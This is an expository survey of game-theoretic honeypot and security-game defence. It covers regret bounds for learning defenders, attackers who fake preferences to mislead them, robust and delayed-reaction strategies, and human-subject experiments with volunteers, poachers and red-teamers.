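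Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri (2022), in *Moving Target Defense under Uncertainty for Web Applications*, consider a defender who doesn't know which exploits exist. The defender switches between several versions of a web application, each with its own vulnerabilities, to disrupt the attacker's reconnaissance. Switching has a known cost. The defender learns only its own reward in each round, and usually picks the version with the highest estimated reward after subtracting the switching cost and some random noise.

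In simulations based on the US National Vulnerability Database, this defender did about as well as one that knew all the vulnerabilities and payoffs. Against a best-responding attacker, its improvement over random switching was 71 and 72 percent larger than that of two other learning methods with the same information. But each version's vulnerabilities stayed the same during the game, so the experiment tested how well the defender copes without knowing the exploits, but not what happens when new ones arrive. The algorithm also gives old rounds as much weight as recent ones, which would probably make it slow to react to new exploits.

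### When more attackers arrive

An intruder who takes over more machines can attack more targets at once. Chen and colleagues call the number of targets that one attacker hits its intensity. In their model, the number of attackers, their types and their intensities can all vary from round to round in any pattern, including the worst one for the defender. Each attacker sees the defender's coverage and chooses the targets with the highest expected payoffs.

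Let C be the largest number of attackers in a round, K the number of types, and F the largest intensity. The limit on regret depends on what the defender learns after each round:

| Feedback | Limit on regret over T rounds | How attackers may be chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Every attacker's type and intensity | 4CF√(K(F + 1)T) | In response to earlier rounds |
| Number of attacks on each target | 4CF√(dT ln M) | In advance, before the game starts |

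Here M is the number of corner strategies, the candidate defences from the previous section, and d is at most K × F.

The defender can learn from attack counts alone because it already knows each corner's payoff against each combination of attacker type and intensity. The only unknowns are how many attackers of each combination there were. With two types and two intensities, there are four such numbers, so the payoffs of at most four well-chosen corners determine the payoffs of all the others. Each round's result therefore improves the estimates for all the corners, up to 560 of them in a network with four servers and two attacker types.

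Suppose at most two attackers come to that network in a round and each hits one or two targets. Regret then can't exceed 8 per round. The guaranteed limit on regret falls to 0.8 per round after 2,400 rounds if the defender has full information, and after about 10,100 if the defender has only attack counts.

In general, no learning rule can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. Chen and colleagues give a lower bound of C√T/(4√3), based on a game with two targets and one attacker type, in which a coin toss decides whether the attackers hit one target or both. The difference in performance between two fixed defences follows a random walk. After T rounds, one is typically ahead by an amount proportional to √T by luck, and no learner could have predicted which. For a game of this size, the upper bound with full information is 96 times the lower bound, so the constants remain uncertain.

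These results assume that the defender knows both sides' payoffs, every possible attacker type, and the maximum number and intensity of attackers. They don't cover an attacker with unfamiliar goals. They also still measure regret against the best fixed strategy, so an outdated defence can have low regret, as it did with the two equal servers. In the simulation of the algorithm that uses only attack counts, the mix of attackers changes every 250 rounds, but the best defence stays the same throughout. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether the algorithm can adapt when the best defence changes.

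### When machines leave the network

*Honeypot Allocation for Cyber Deception in Dynamic Tactical Networks* extends its attack-graph game to a Markov game in which each state is a surviving network. Machines leave one at a time, and both players see each departure. The weight given to a machine's departure is

1 − (its value / the highest value) × (its number of links / the highest number of links).

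A machine with half the highest value and half the highest number of links gets a weight of 0.75 for leaving, while one with the highest value and the most links never leaves. These weights can add up to more than one, so they have to be rescaled to work as probabilities.

The defender could simply solve the game again after each departure. The paper also proposes planning ahead, by giving each state s the value

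V(s) = max over odds of min over attacks of [today's payoff + γ × average V of the next state],

where γ is a discount factor. In the simulations, planning ahead left the attacker with a smaller reward than responding only to the current network, and random placement did worst. In a 50-node network, the advantage of planning was largest at the start and disappeared in the last state, where no further departures were possible.

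Neither player influences which machine leaves, so the average future value adds the same amount to every cell of today's payoff table and doesn't change the best probabilities for either player's choices. Judging from the equation, planning ahead should help only if today's payoff also depends on the next network, which the model allows, or if moving a honeypot is slow or expensive.

The earlier network with two routes to a database can illustrate this. The two useful placements gave these payoffs:

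| Defender's payoff | Attack via the web server | Attack via the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot between web server and database | 77 | −113 |
| Honeypot between laptop and database | −123 | 87 |

In equilibrium, the defender puts the honeypot on the web server's route with probability 0.525 and gets an average payoff of −18. Suppose the laptop has a 75 percent chance of leaving before the attack, and the attacker will see whether it has left. If the defender can't move the honeypot in time, the equilibrium odds still average −18, but always using the web server's route averages 0.75 × 77 − 0.25 × 113 = 29.5. If the defender can move the honeypot without penalty, solving the game again after the laptop leaves is better than either, averaging 0.75 × 77 − 0.25 × 18 = 53.25. When the laptop is more likely to stay than to leave, the original odds are best for a defender who can't move the honeypot.

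The number of states is a practical obstacle. In the paper's 20-node network, 14 machines are neither entry points nor targets, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible surviving networks. Looking only two departures ahead reduces this to 272 states by the paper's count, and ignoring machines that aren't on any attack path reduces it to 19. With 100 nodes and two honeypots, this second shortcut cut the running time by 44 percent. But the two versions give different values for the same starting network, which shouldn't happen if the ignored departures are irrelevant. Leaving them out probably makes the remaining departures seem more likely than they are.

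Even a defender who doesn't look ahead has to list the possible placements and attack paths again after every departure, then fill in a new payoff table and solve it. Sayed and colleagues estimate that the time to solve the table grows roughly as (D + P)^2.37, where D is the number of placements and P the number of paths. With two honeypots, doubling the number of edges multiplies D by about four, so the solving time could rise by a factor of up to 27 even if the number of paths stayed the same. They want an answer in under a second, so they try replacing the solver with a language model, which a later section covers.

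Another option is to start from an earlier solution. Harris, Anagnostides and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learning in Games*, prove that zero-sum games solved in sequence take fewer steps if their equilibria are close together. If all the equilibria lie in a region a tenth as wide as the set of possible strategies, the number of steps per game eventually falls by a factor of at least 100. If the games have nothing in common, the method still matches the known guarantee for solving them separately. In tests on poker endgames, it was often about ten times faster. The theorem assumes that every game has the same available strategies, so a modeller would have to represent a missing machine as a change in payoffs.

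A model with states can also capture lasting effects of the players' own decisions. *No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Stackelberg Games* (2022) adds a state to repeated leader-follower games for this reason, and because the standard version can't represent resources or preferences that change over time.

### Preparing for the worst case

An owner who expects change can also use robust optimisation, which looks for the odds that minimise the loss under the worst payoff table in a given range. It involves no learning, so this limit on the loss holds from the first day, even if the payoffs change daily within the range and the attacker always knows them.

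Suppose the owner of the four servers knows only that the test server is worth between 2 and 6. A higher value never hurts the attacker, so the worst case is 6. The robust odds are therefore the equilibrium odds for a value of 6.

| Attacker's best gain | Test server worth 2 | Test server worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds for a value of 2 | 4.71 | 6 |
| Odds for a value of 6 | 5.11 | 5.11 |

With the robust odds, the defender loses 0.40 more per round if the value is still 2, and 0.89 less if it has risen to 6. Of these two sets of odds, the robust ones give the lower average loss if the chance of a rise is above about 31 percent.

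The extra loss from a robust defence depends on how the uncertainty is distributed. If every server might be worth up to 20 percent more than the owner thinks, the worst case multiplies all the values by 1.2, and the best odds don't change. But if any server might be worth as much as 10, the robust defence is to give all four equal coverage. That guarantees a loss of at most 7.5, which is 2.79 more than necessary if the original values were right.

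A value slightly outside the range does limited damage, because the argument behind the 2d bound still applies. If the test server turns out to be worth 7, the defender concedes 5.96 a round with the odds chosen for a value of 6, compared with 5.44 at the exact equilibrium and 7 with the original odds.

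## Can a patient attacker exploit a defender that learns?

The learning defenders in the last two sections adjust to the attacks they see. An attacker who knows this can choose an attack partly for its effect on later defences, even if it gains less immediately. Ordinary regret doesn't measure how much this harms the defender, because it compares the chosen defence with an alternative against the same attacks, even though an attacker who reacts to the defence would have attacked differently under the alternative.

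### When low regret is the wrong goal

In the earlier monitoring game, routine monitoring earns the defender 3 against a restrained attack and 0 against a full one, while intensive monitoring earns 5 and 1. Suppose the attacker starts with restraint, then in each later round uses restraint if the defender's previous choice was routine monitoring and attacks fully if it was intensive monitoring.

| Defence over 100 rounds | Defender's payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
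|---|---|---|---|
| Always intensive | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always routine | 300 | 200 | 0 |

With intensive monitoring, the defender earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Routine monitoring would have earned even less against the same attacks, so the ordinary regret is zero. But if the defender had used routine monitoring from the start, the attacker would have stayed restrained, and the defender would have earned 300. The last column shows the difference between what the defender would have earned this way and what it did earn, which is 2T − 4 over T rounds.

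Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to capture the difference. Let u_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the defender's payoff in round t after the moves x₁ to x_t, including the attacker's reactions to those moves. Then

P_T = max over x of [u₁(x) + u₂(x, x) + … + u_T(x, …, x)] − [u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₁, x₂) + … + u_T(x₁, …, x_T)].

If the attacker ignores the defender's moves, this is the same as ordinary regret.

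In the monitoring game, no defence does well by both measures. Intensive monitoring earns at least 1 more than routine monitoring against any given attack, so a no-regret algorithm has to use it in nearly every round, and earns about a third of what it could have. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that the same conflict exists for other opponents with short memories. It also shows that the conflict disappears if both sides use no-regret algorithms that react only slightly to the last few rounds, as most standard ones do. A network owner can't rely on this, because an attacker who plans ahead has no reason to use such an algorithm.

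Research on learning in security games often assumes that attackers don't plan ahead. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) argues that its regret measure is well motivated for security games because followers in them maximise their immediate payoff. In *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020), an adversary picks each day's attacker type after seeing the defender's past play. But each attacker still responds only to that day's defence, and the regret benchmark keeps the sequence of types fixed.

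### How an attacker can fake its preferences

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that fits the two-server network. The owner loses 1 if a thief gets into either server. The thief values the database at 3 and the mail server at 1, and sees the odds before attacking. An owner who knows this covers the database with probability just under 3/4. The thief still attacks the database, and on average gains about 3/4 while the owner loses about 1/4.

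If the owner has to learn the thief's values by watching, the thief can behave like a vandal who values both servers at 1. The owner then covers each server half the time. The thief attacks the database and gains 3/2, and the owner loses 1/2. A real vandal would be indifferent between the servers at that coverage, so the attacks on the database don't reveal that the attacker is the thief.

Gan and colleagues don't count what the thief gives up while the owner is still learning. To count it, suppose the owner knows that the intruder is either the thief or the vandal, and spends one day testing which by covering the database with probability 0.6. At that probability, a vandal would attack the mail server, while a thief who wasn't pretending would attack the database.

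| Thief's expected gain | Test day | Each later day |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the database on the test day | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Attacks the mail server, like a vandal | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The thief gives up 0.6 once to gain an extra 0.75 on every later day. With a discount factor of δ, this is worthwhile if

0.6 < 0.75 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ > 4/9.

At δ = 0.9, the extra gains are worth 6.75 in total, more than eleven times the sacrifice.

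In security games like this one, Gan and colleagues prove that the attacker can always do best by leading the defender to play its maximin strategy, the odds that maximise the defender's payoff against the worst possible attack. The defender could have calculated these odds from its own payoffs without observing the attacker. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea beyond security games and shows that the follower can always compute fake payoffs that are optimal or nearly so.

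The owner can make the disguise less attractive. After concluding that the intruder is a vandal, the owner could cover the database with probability 0.50 and the mail server with probability 0.49, leaving the honeypot off 1 percent of the time. A real vandal would then prefer the mail server, so a thief pretending to be one has to attack it too. The thief then gains 0.51 a day, less than the 0.75 from behaving as a thief. The change raises the owner's loss against a real vandal from 0.50 to 0.51 a day.

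With only two types, the defender loses almost nothing under this solution. In a similar example about poachers, the policy in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) raises the defender's average payoff from 0 to 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if all poachers were honest. But the paper proves that in Stackelberg games with many types, even approximating the best policy of this kind is NP-hard. For security games, the other 2019 paper gives a polynomial-time method that is optimal by that paper's own measure of a policy's quality.

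Both papers assume that the attacker keeps pretending forever, but an intruder who plans to leave soon has no reason to. They could attack only the mail server until the owner moves the honeypot there for good, then steal the database and leave.

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study how much damage limited deception can do. In their incentive-design game, which isn't a security game, a leader sets incentives for a follower and sees only noisy versions of the follower's actions. The follower's total deception, measured as the sum of squared distances between its actions and its honest responses, can be at most C. The lowest regret the leader can guarantee over T rounds is of order log T if C is small, and of order C if C is between log T and T. They also give an example in which a little deception helps the leader by offsetting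 a bias in the leader's learning rule.

### Reacting slowly

The thief's plan depends on the owner using the test result quickly. Suppose the owner doesn't act on it until D days after the test, and plays odds fixed in advance until then. The disguise now pays only if

0.6 < 0.75 × δ^D/(1 − δ).

| Discount factor δ | Effective horizon 1/(1 − δ) | Delay that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 days | 2 days |
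| 0.9 | 10 days | 24 days |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 481 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | 7,128 days |

If we read δ as the chance of another round, an intruder with a 10 percent chance of being shut down each day isn't very dangerous to a defender that learns. But an intruder with a 0.1 percent daily chance would find the disguise worthwhile even if the owner waited 19 years to act.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, build a general method on this idea. If the defender's choices never depend on the last D rounds, today's attack can't affect the attacker's payoffs until D rounds from now. With payoffs between 0 and 1, everything from then on is worth at most δ^D/(1 − δ) today. Write H for the effective horizon 1/(1 − δ). A delay of

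D = H × ln(H/ε)

brings that amount down to ε, so the attacker will never give up more than ε in a single round to mislead the defender. For δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the delay is 53 rounds.

The defender then faces an attacker who is nearly honest, and needs a learning rule that tolerates small errors. The errors matter when two targets are almost equally attractive, because a tiny sacrifice is then enough to change which one the attacker hits. Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm, called Clinch, works roughly as follows:

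1. Keep a lower and an upper bound on the coverage that each target needs.
2. Try the defence at the centre of the remaining possibilities.
3. If the attacker hits target i, conclude that i needs at least about as much coverage as it just had. Raise its lower bound to that level, minus a safety margin proportional to ε.
4. Repeat until the bounds are close together, then remove coverage from targets that the attacker wouldn't choose anyway.

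Clinch searches for the defence that leaves the attacker with the lowest payoff. By Korzhyk and colleagues' argument, that defence is also the defender's best commitment, so one search is enough, whereas earlier methods ran a separate search for each target. With n targets, the number of tests Clinch needs grows roughly in proportion to n, compared with n³ for the best earlier method.

Between tests, the defender has to wait for the delay to pass, and plays the best defence found so far. The waiting becomes cheaper as that defence improves. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the regret over T rounds is at most

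n × (log T + H).

The benchmark here is the best commitment against an attacker who always best-responds. The defender needs to know δ to choose the delay. A defender who doesn't know δ can instead run several searches side by side with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which multiplies the bound by about log T.

The bound is good for a defender who plays thousands of rounds, but weak for an owner who moves a honeypot once a day. With four servers and H = 100, n × H alone is 400, while regret over a year can't exceed 365. The theorem also assumes a single attacker whose payoffs never change. If threats do change, observations can be out of date before the owner uses them. In the example from the previous section, an owner with four servers did best to forget old observations about every 81 days, but the thief with δ = 0.99 stays honest only if the owner waits 481 days before using an observation.

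### How much can the attacker remember?

An attacker can also respond only to the defender's first move, as in an example by Arora, Dekel and Tewari. In a honeypot version of it, suppose that if the honeypot is on server A on the first day, the defender loses 1 every day after that, wherever the honeypot goes. If it is on server B, the defender never loses anything. A defender who chooses the first server by coin toss has an expected policy regret of (T − 1)/2 over T days, but an ordinary regret of zero, because no later placement changes the losses. A similar attacker exists for every learning rule, so no rule can guarantee low policy regret against attackers with unlimited memory.

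If the attacker's behaviour depends only on the defender's last m moves, the defender can use batches. It repeats one action for τ rounds, gives the average result to an ordinary learning algorithm as if it were a single round, and then lets the algorithm choose the next action. After the first m rounds of a batch, the attacker behaves as though the defender had always played that action. If the original algorithm's regret after J rounds is R(J), the policy regret is at most

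τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

If the defender sees only its own payoffs, the best choice of τ gives policy regret of order T^(2/3), so halving the regret per round takes about eight times as many rounds.

A honeypot owner should treat each set of odds as an action, keep the odds the same during a batch, and draw a new placement every day. If the honeypot stays in one place for a whole batch, the attacker can learn where it is. In the first two-server game, against an attacker who hits whichever server was open the day before, an owner loses 1 a day by always covering the database and 3 a day by always covering the mail server. An algorithm that compares only these fixed placements can therefore have no policy regret and still lose 1 a day, more than the 3/4 lost with the equilibrium odds.

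Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, study a stronger form of policy regret. The alternative strategy can itself react to history and change over time, and the opponents react to it in turn. They prove that regret per round can't always go to zero if any of these is allowed:

- The alternative strategy changes without limit, so that it can match an opponent's moves exactly.
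- The alternative strategy has perfect recall. Even a fixed rule can then count the rounds and prescribe a different move for each.
- The opponent has perfect recall.

The proof of the last result uses an opponent who remembers only one round. In round one, this opponent makes one of two special moves, which determines whether it will copy the player's first action or do the opposite in round two. From then on it repeats its own last action, which preserves the effect of round one. With the right special move, the opponent has at least an even chance of repeating the action that is worse for the player. The player then averages at most 2.5 a round, when a fixed action would have earned at least 3. This doesn't contradict the result about batches, because there the attacker can't use its own past moves as a memory.

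Liu and colleagues therefore require the opponent's memory to fade. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of each action after one history must be at least 1 − γ^(L+1) times its probability after the other, where γ is below 1. With γ = 1/2, an attacker who has seen the same last nine rounds must choose each action with the same probability, to within 0.1 percent, whatever happened before. The condition also applies when L = 0, so any action the attacker might take after one history must have a nonzero probability after every other history. This excludes the attacker in the monitoring game, who never attacks fully after routine monitoring and always does after intensive monitoring.

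If memories fade and the alternative strategy changes slowly, low regret is possible, although the general method requires solving an optimisation problem that may be intractable. The paper's more practical algorithm also needs the opponents to change their strategies slowly. Let Δ be the total change in the opponents' strategies and the alternative strategy. Ignoring other factors, the regret per round falls below ε after a number of rounds of order Δ/ε⁴. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 rounds, or 27 years of daily placements. The algorithm also uses the probabilities of how the opponents would have responded to every possible recent history, whereas a network owner often does not know even which server the intruder attacked.

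### What does a fixed defence give up?

In a zero-sum game, even a patient attacker can't manipulate a defender who draws each day's honeypot placement from the equilibrium probabilities. If the game isn't zero-sum, the maximin probabilities give the same kind of protection.

A no-regret algorithm is also fairly safe in a zero-sum game, because its average loss is at most V plus its regret per round, even against a patient attacker. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example, who switched from server A to server B after 100 days, had attacked A only to draw the honeypot there. They would still have gained only about 100 over the full 200 days, which is what they would have expected against an owner who tossed a coin every day, because they gave up about as much in the first 100 days as the trick gained them in the second.

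An owner who never learns gives up the chance to do better than V against a weak attacker, such as one who tries the database every day. In the thief and vandal example, an owner who plays the maximin odds loses 1/2 a day, while one who has correctly identified the thief loses 1/4. The deceived owner also loses 1/2, so deception in this example removes the benefit of learning but leaves the owner no worse off than a fixed defence would.

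In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) show that a defender in a zero-sum game can keep most of the safety of the equilibrium odds and still exploit a weak opponent. Their algorithm mixes the equilibrium odds with a standard learning rule, which starts with very little weight. When the equilibrium odds seem to be doing much worse than some other strategy, the algorithm restarts the learning rule with twice the weight. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the defender's expected total loss is at most 1 more than with the equilibrium odds, however long the game lasts. In the four-server network, where the database is worth 10, the expected extra loss is at most 10.

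The defender sees only its own losses, so it has to keep trying every option to learn which is best. Playing the equilibrium odds does this without extra losses, but only for the options they include, and slowly for the ones they rarely use. The guaranteed limit on regret is proportional to √T divided by the smallest probability in the mix. In the four-server network, leaving out the test server, the smallest probability is the mail server's, at 1/17. After a year, the main term in the limit is about 481, which exceeds the largest possible regret of 365. The defender might exploit a weak attacker much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

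The guaranteed gain also applies only against attackers who don't react to the defence. An intruder might attack the database every day until the owner settles on keeping the honeypot there, and then move to another server. The owner may gain nothing from learning against that intruder, but the limit on the extra loss still holds.

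## How do these defences fare against human attackers?

Most of the evidence for learning defenders so far has come from simulated attackers. Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues (2019) studied human attackers in *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms*. They recruited 304 volunteers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each volunteer attacked a five-node network for 50 rounds. In every round, the defender turned some of the nodes into honeypots, and the volunteer attacked one node or passed for zero points.

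| Node | Points if real | Points if honeypot | Defender's cost to protect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −5 | 10 |
| 2 | +20 | −20 | 20 |
| 3 | +15 | −10 | 15 |
| 4 | +15 | −5 | 15 |
| 5 | +20 | −15 | 20 |

The defender could spend up to 40 a round, enough for nodes 2 and 5, for example, or nodes 1, 3 and 4. Volunteers could see the points at stake on each node, but after an attack they learned only their own score. They earned $1 for taking part and up to $3.25 more for scoring well.

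Each volunteer faced one of three defenders:

- The fixed defender always protected nodes 2 and 5.
- The "equilibrium" defender drew a new placement each round, protecting nodes 2 and 5 with probability 0.557, nodes 1, 3 and 4 with probability 0.303, nodes 2 and 3 with probability 0.095, and nodes 3 and 5 with probability 0.045.
- The learning defender used a rule called LLR, short for "Learning with Linear Rewards". It works like the UCB rule described earlier, except that it picks the affordable set of nodes with the highest total score.

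| Defender | Volunteers' average score | Median | Best expected score against a known defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 611.93 | 675 | 750 |
| "Equilibrium" | 247.81 | 290 | 447 |
| Learning | 172.6 | 160 | not reported |

The learning defender did best, although its advantage over the "equilibrium" defender appeared only after at least 20 rounds. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that decoy systems have to adapt, because otherwise attackers easily learn the defence.

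### Was it really an equilibrium?

The 447 in the table comes from attacking node 4 in every round, which yields an average of 8.94 points. No other node yields more than 5.46. If node 4 is the attacker's only best response, the defender should always protect it, but this defender protects it in only 30 percent of rounds. The published mix therefore can't be part of a Nash equilibrium.

We can work out the correct mix from the payoffs. (The conference paper gives a value for node 3 that would make it worth 25 points, but the volunteers' screen showed 15, which matches the workshop version by Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues, *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*.) The payoffs aren't zero-sum as written, because the defender's reward for a capture is the node's full value. But the equilibrium strategies are still those of a zero-sum game, for the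 same reason as in Park and Dagher's non-zero-sum model.

Suppose an attacker gains g from attacking a node when it is real and loses l when it is a honeypot. By the earlier formula for attackers who lose something when caught, limiting the attacker's expected payoff to V requires coverage of (g − V)/(g + l) on that node.

With a budget of 40, the defender can never protect more than two of nodes 2 to 5 at once, so their coverages can't add up to more than 2. Setting the sum equal to 2 gives

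(20 − V)/40 + (15 − V)/25 + (15 − V)/20 + (20 − V)/35 = 2,

and V = 2.94. No defence can do better than this. The defender can achieve it, to within rounding, by protecting

- nodes 1, 3 and 4 with probability 0.471,
- nodes 2 and 5 with probability 0.385,
- nodes 4 and 5 with probability 0.091,
- nodes 2 and 4 with probability 0.041,
- nodes 3 and 5 with probability 0.012.

| Node | Published coverage | Attacker's expected points | Correct coverage | Attacker's expected points |
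|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.303 | 5.46 | 0.471 | 2.94 |
| 2 | 0.652 | −6.08 | 0.426 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 0.443 | 3.93 | 0.483 | 2.93 |
| 4 | 0.303 | 8.94 | 0.603 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 0.602 | −1.06 | 0.488 | 2.92 |

The published mix seems to solve a version of the game without attack costs. Gutierrez and colleagues give each node a value and charge the attacker a cost for every attack, successful or not. Node 4, for example, has a value of 20 and a cost of 5. Without these costs, the mix would be the equilibrium, leaving the attacker with about 13.93 from each of nodes 2 to 5 and less from node 1. The costs make high-cost nodes such as 2 and 5 less attractive to the attacker, so the mix protects them too much and node 4 too little.

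An attacker facing the correct mix can expect at most about 148 points over 50 rounds, even knowing all the probabilities. Every node yields almost the same number of points on average, so an attacker has nothing useful to learn. Against the learning defender, the volunteers averaged 172.6 points, about 25 above that limit and a gap of roughly twice the standard error of their average.

The experiment therefore shows that a learning defender can beat a badly calculated fixed mix, but not that it can beat an equilibrium. Nobody tested the correct mix on volunteers, and luck could have moved an average over 100 people by about ten points either way. But the limit of 148 on the expected score doesn't depend on how volunteers behave. A learning defender could in principle do better than that limit by exploiting people's mistakes, though this one didn't.

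### Simple rules beat the learning defender

Gutierrez and colleagues also ran five simulated attackers against LLR, 100 times each.

| Attacker | Average score against LLR |
|---|---|
| Volunteers | 172.6 |
| Memory model | 198.9 |
| Explores less and less as the game goes on | 265.1 |
| Repeats a success, moves at random after a honeypot | 292.4 |
| Explores in 20 percent of rounds | 303.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 332 |

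The fourth attacker needs to remember only its last attack, but it took almost twice as many points as the correct equilibrium mix would have allowed. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible success rates for each node, draws one rate at random for each node, and attacks the node that looks best on those draws. The memory model, based on the psychological theory of instance-based learning, bases its choices on the results of past attacks and gives the most weight to recent ones.

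Of the models Gutierrez and colleagues built to predict people's choices, Thompson sampling and the memory model came closest to matching how often volunteers changed nodes and how often they picked the best one. But Thompson sampling scored nearly twice as much against LLR as the volunteers did, so a model can match how people move around a network and still mispredict how much damage they do.

LLR also doesn't randomise after its opening moves, so an attacker who knew the rule and those moves could run a copy of it, feed in their own attacks, and work out every placement in advance. According to the workshop paper, an attacker can never fully exploit LLR because they don't see the placements, but this attacker wouldn't need to see them. At least one node worth 15 or more is always unprotected, so they would collect at least 750 points, as much as anyone could take from the fixed defender.

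### Modelling attackers who make mistakes

A defender who wants to exploit human error needs a model of it. The most common one in security games is quantal response, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. If U_i is the attacker's expected gain from target i, the probability of an attack there is

e^(λU_i) / (e^(λU₁) + e^(λU₂) + … + e^(λU_n)).

With λ = 0, the attacker chooses completely at random. As λ rises, they come closer to always choosing the best target.

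In the original two-server game, the defender covers the database with probability 3/4 at equilibrium and loses 0.75 a day. If the attacker follows quantal response with λ = 1, the defender does best to raise that probability to 0.88. The mail server is then the better target, worth 0.88 to the attacker, but they still try the database 37 percent of the time, where they gain only 0.36 on average. The defender's loss falls to 0.69 a day, which is 0.06 less than at equilibrium. If the model is wrong and the attacker always picks the better target, the loss rises to 0.88, which is 0.13 more than at equilibrium.

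Later models replace the expected gain with a weighted sum of things that people seem to notice:

S_i = ω₁ × coverage + ω₂ × reward + ω₃ × penalty.

This version is called subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR. The defender estimates the weights from past attacks.

### Five rounds against poachers

In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) tested several of these models over weeks instead of minutes. Mechanical Turk volunteers played poachers in a park divided into 25 cells, with nine rangers each guarding one cell. The volunteers could see each cell's reward, penalty and probability of being guarded, but not where the rangers were that day. This made it a leader-follower game. The poacher's reward was the number of animals in the cell minus a deduction for distance, while the defender lost the full number of animals, so the game wasn't zero-sum.

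Each group played five rounds against one kind of defender, and the defender updated its model after every round. Between 42 and 49 people started in each group, and an average of 38 finished. To keep them coming back, Kar and colleagues sent reminders and paid a $2.50 bonus for completing all five rounds. The five defenders differed in how they modelled the poachers:

| Defender | Assumption about poachers |
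|---|---|
| Maximin | None; it prepares for the worst attack |
| P-SUQR | All poachers share the same weights |
| P-BSUQR | Each observed attack has its own weights |
| P-RSUQR | The worst of the weights seen so far applies |
| SHARP | Poachers also react to their own past successes and failures |

The "P" stands for probability weighting. When Kar and colleagues first fitted plain SUQR, the weight on coverage came out positive, as though poachers were attracted to guarded cells. They prove that the best response to such a model is to guard the same cells every day, which would leave the others permanently open. To fix this, they allowed for people misjudging probabilities, by replacing a coverage of p with

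δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

With the values fitted in one experiment (δ = 1.2 and γ = 1.6), people treat a 10 percent chance of meeting a ranger as about 3 percent and a 75 percent chance as about 87 percent. This is the opposite of the pattern in prospect theory, a well-known account of decisions under risk, in which people exaggerate small probabilities and underrate large ones.

All five defenders played maximin in the first round because they had no data yet. In the second round, every model except SHARP did significantly worse than maximin. In one park layout, the defender's payoff was −5.26 with P-SUQR, −0.18 with maximin and −0.10 with SHARP. P-SUQR needed all five rounds to overtake maximin's total in another layout, and the two other SUQR models never caught up. P-BSUQR did worst throughout, although its unweighted version was the original basis for PAWS, a system for planning ranger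 patrols.

Kar and colleagues attribute the problem to the kind of data rather than the amount. In the first round, poachers had seen only one set of coverage probabilities, so their attacks revealed little about how they would respond to different ones. A model fitted to those attacks could recommend a very different defence with far too much confidence. A honeypot owner with a month of logs collected under a single set of probabilities has the same problem.

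SHARP avoids some of this by relying less on its data in early rounds. It also accounts for past success, because 75.2 percent of poachers who succeeded in one round attacked a similar cell in the next, compared with 52.45 percent of those who failed. SHARP gives each type of cell a score based on successes minus failures there, and uses the score to adjust the weights. In an example from the paper, one round of unbroken success in a cell roughly triples its predicted odds of attack relative to the other cells. For types of cell that poachers haven't seen yet, SHARP uses the scores of the most similar types they have seen.

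SHARP beat all the other defenders in every round after the first, and Kar and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant. Modelling people can therefore help, but a defender with a poor model would have done better with the cautious maximin defence, at least for the first few rounds. SHARP also has no guarantee against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could fail on purpose in some cells to make them look unattractive, much like the thief who pretended to be a vandal.

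### Do paid volunteers behave like intruders?

The volunteers in the honeypot experiment did not need to know anything about computers. Gutierrez and colleagues defend this in the workshop paper by pointing out that every attack on a real node succeeds automatically, so volunteers only have to decide where to attack. They argue that this makes volunteers comparable to expert hackers, who make that decision with the same basic abilities as anyone else.

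*Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, which covers 11,102 games played by 547 people, finds that security intelligence experts were more rational than Mechanical Turk workers. The experts still weren't perfectly rational, and a defence based on SUQR did better against them than one that assumed they were. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), a longer version of the poaching study, also reports good results for SHARP against wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia. The models therefore seem to carry over to experts to some extent, but a defender who relies on data from Mechanical Turk workers will probably overestimate experts' mistakes.

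Real intruders also have more time and more to lose. A volunteer who hits a honeypot loses a few points and tries again six seconds later, while an intruder may lose access to the network. For *‘It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You’* (2025), Reeves and Ashenden interviewed ten people who attack networks for a living, mostly as consultants or members of red teams, which test an organisation's security by trying to break in. The participants planned a route to administrator access through a simulated network of 972 nodes. The researchers then told them that some nodes were decoys and asked for a new route.

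Four of the ten participants couldn't name a route. One participant said they "might give up and find a softer target". The other six chose routes that averaged 7.7 nodes instead of 6.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people (p = 0.109).

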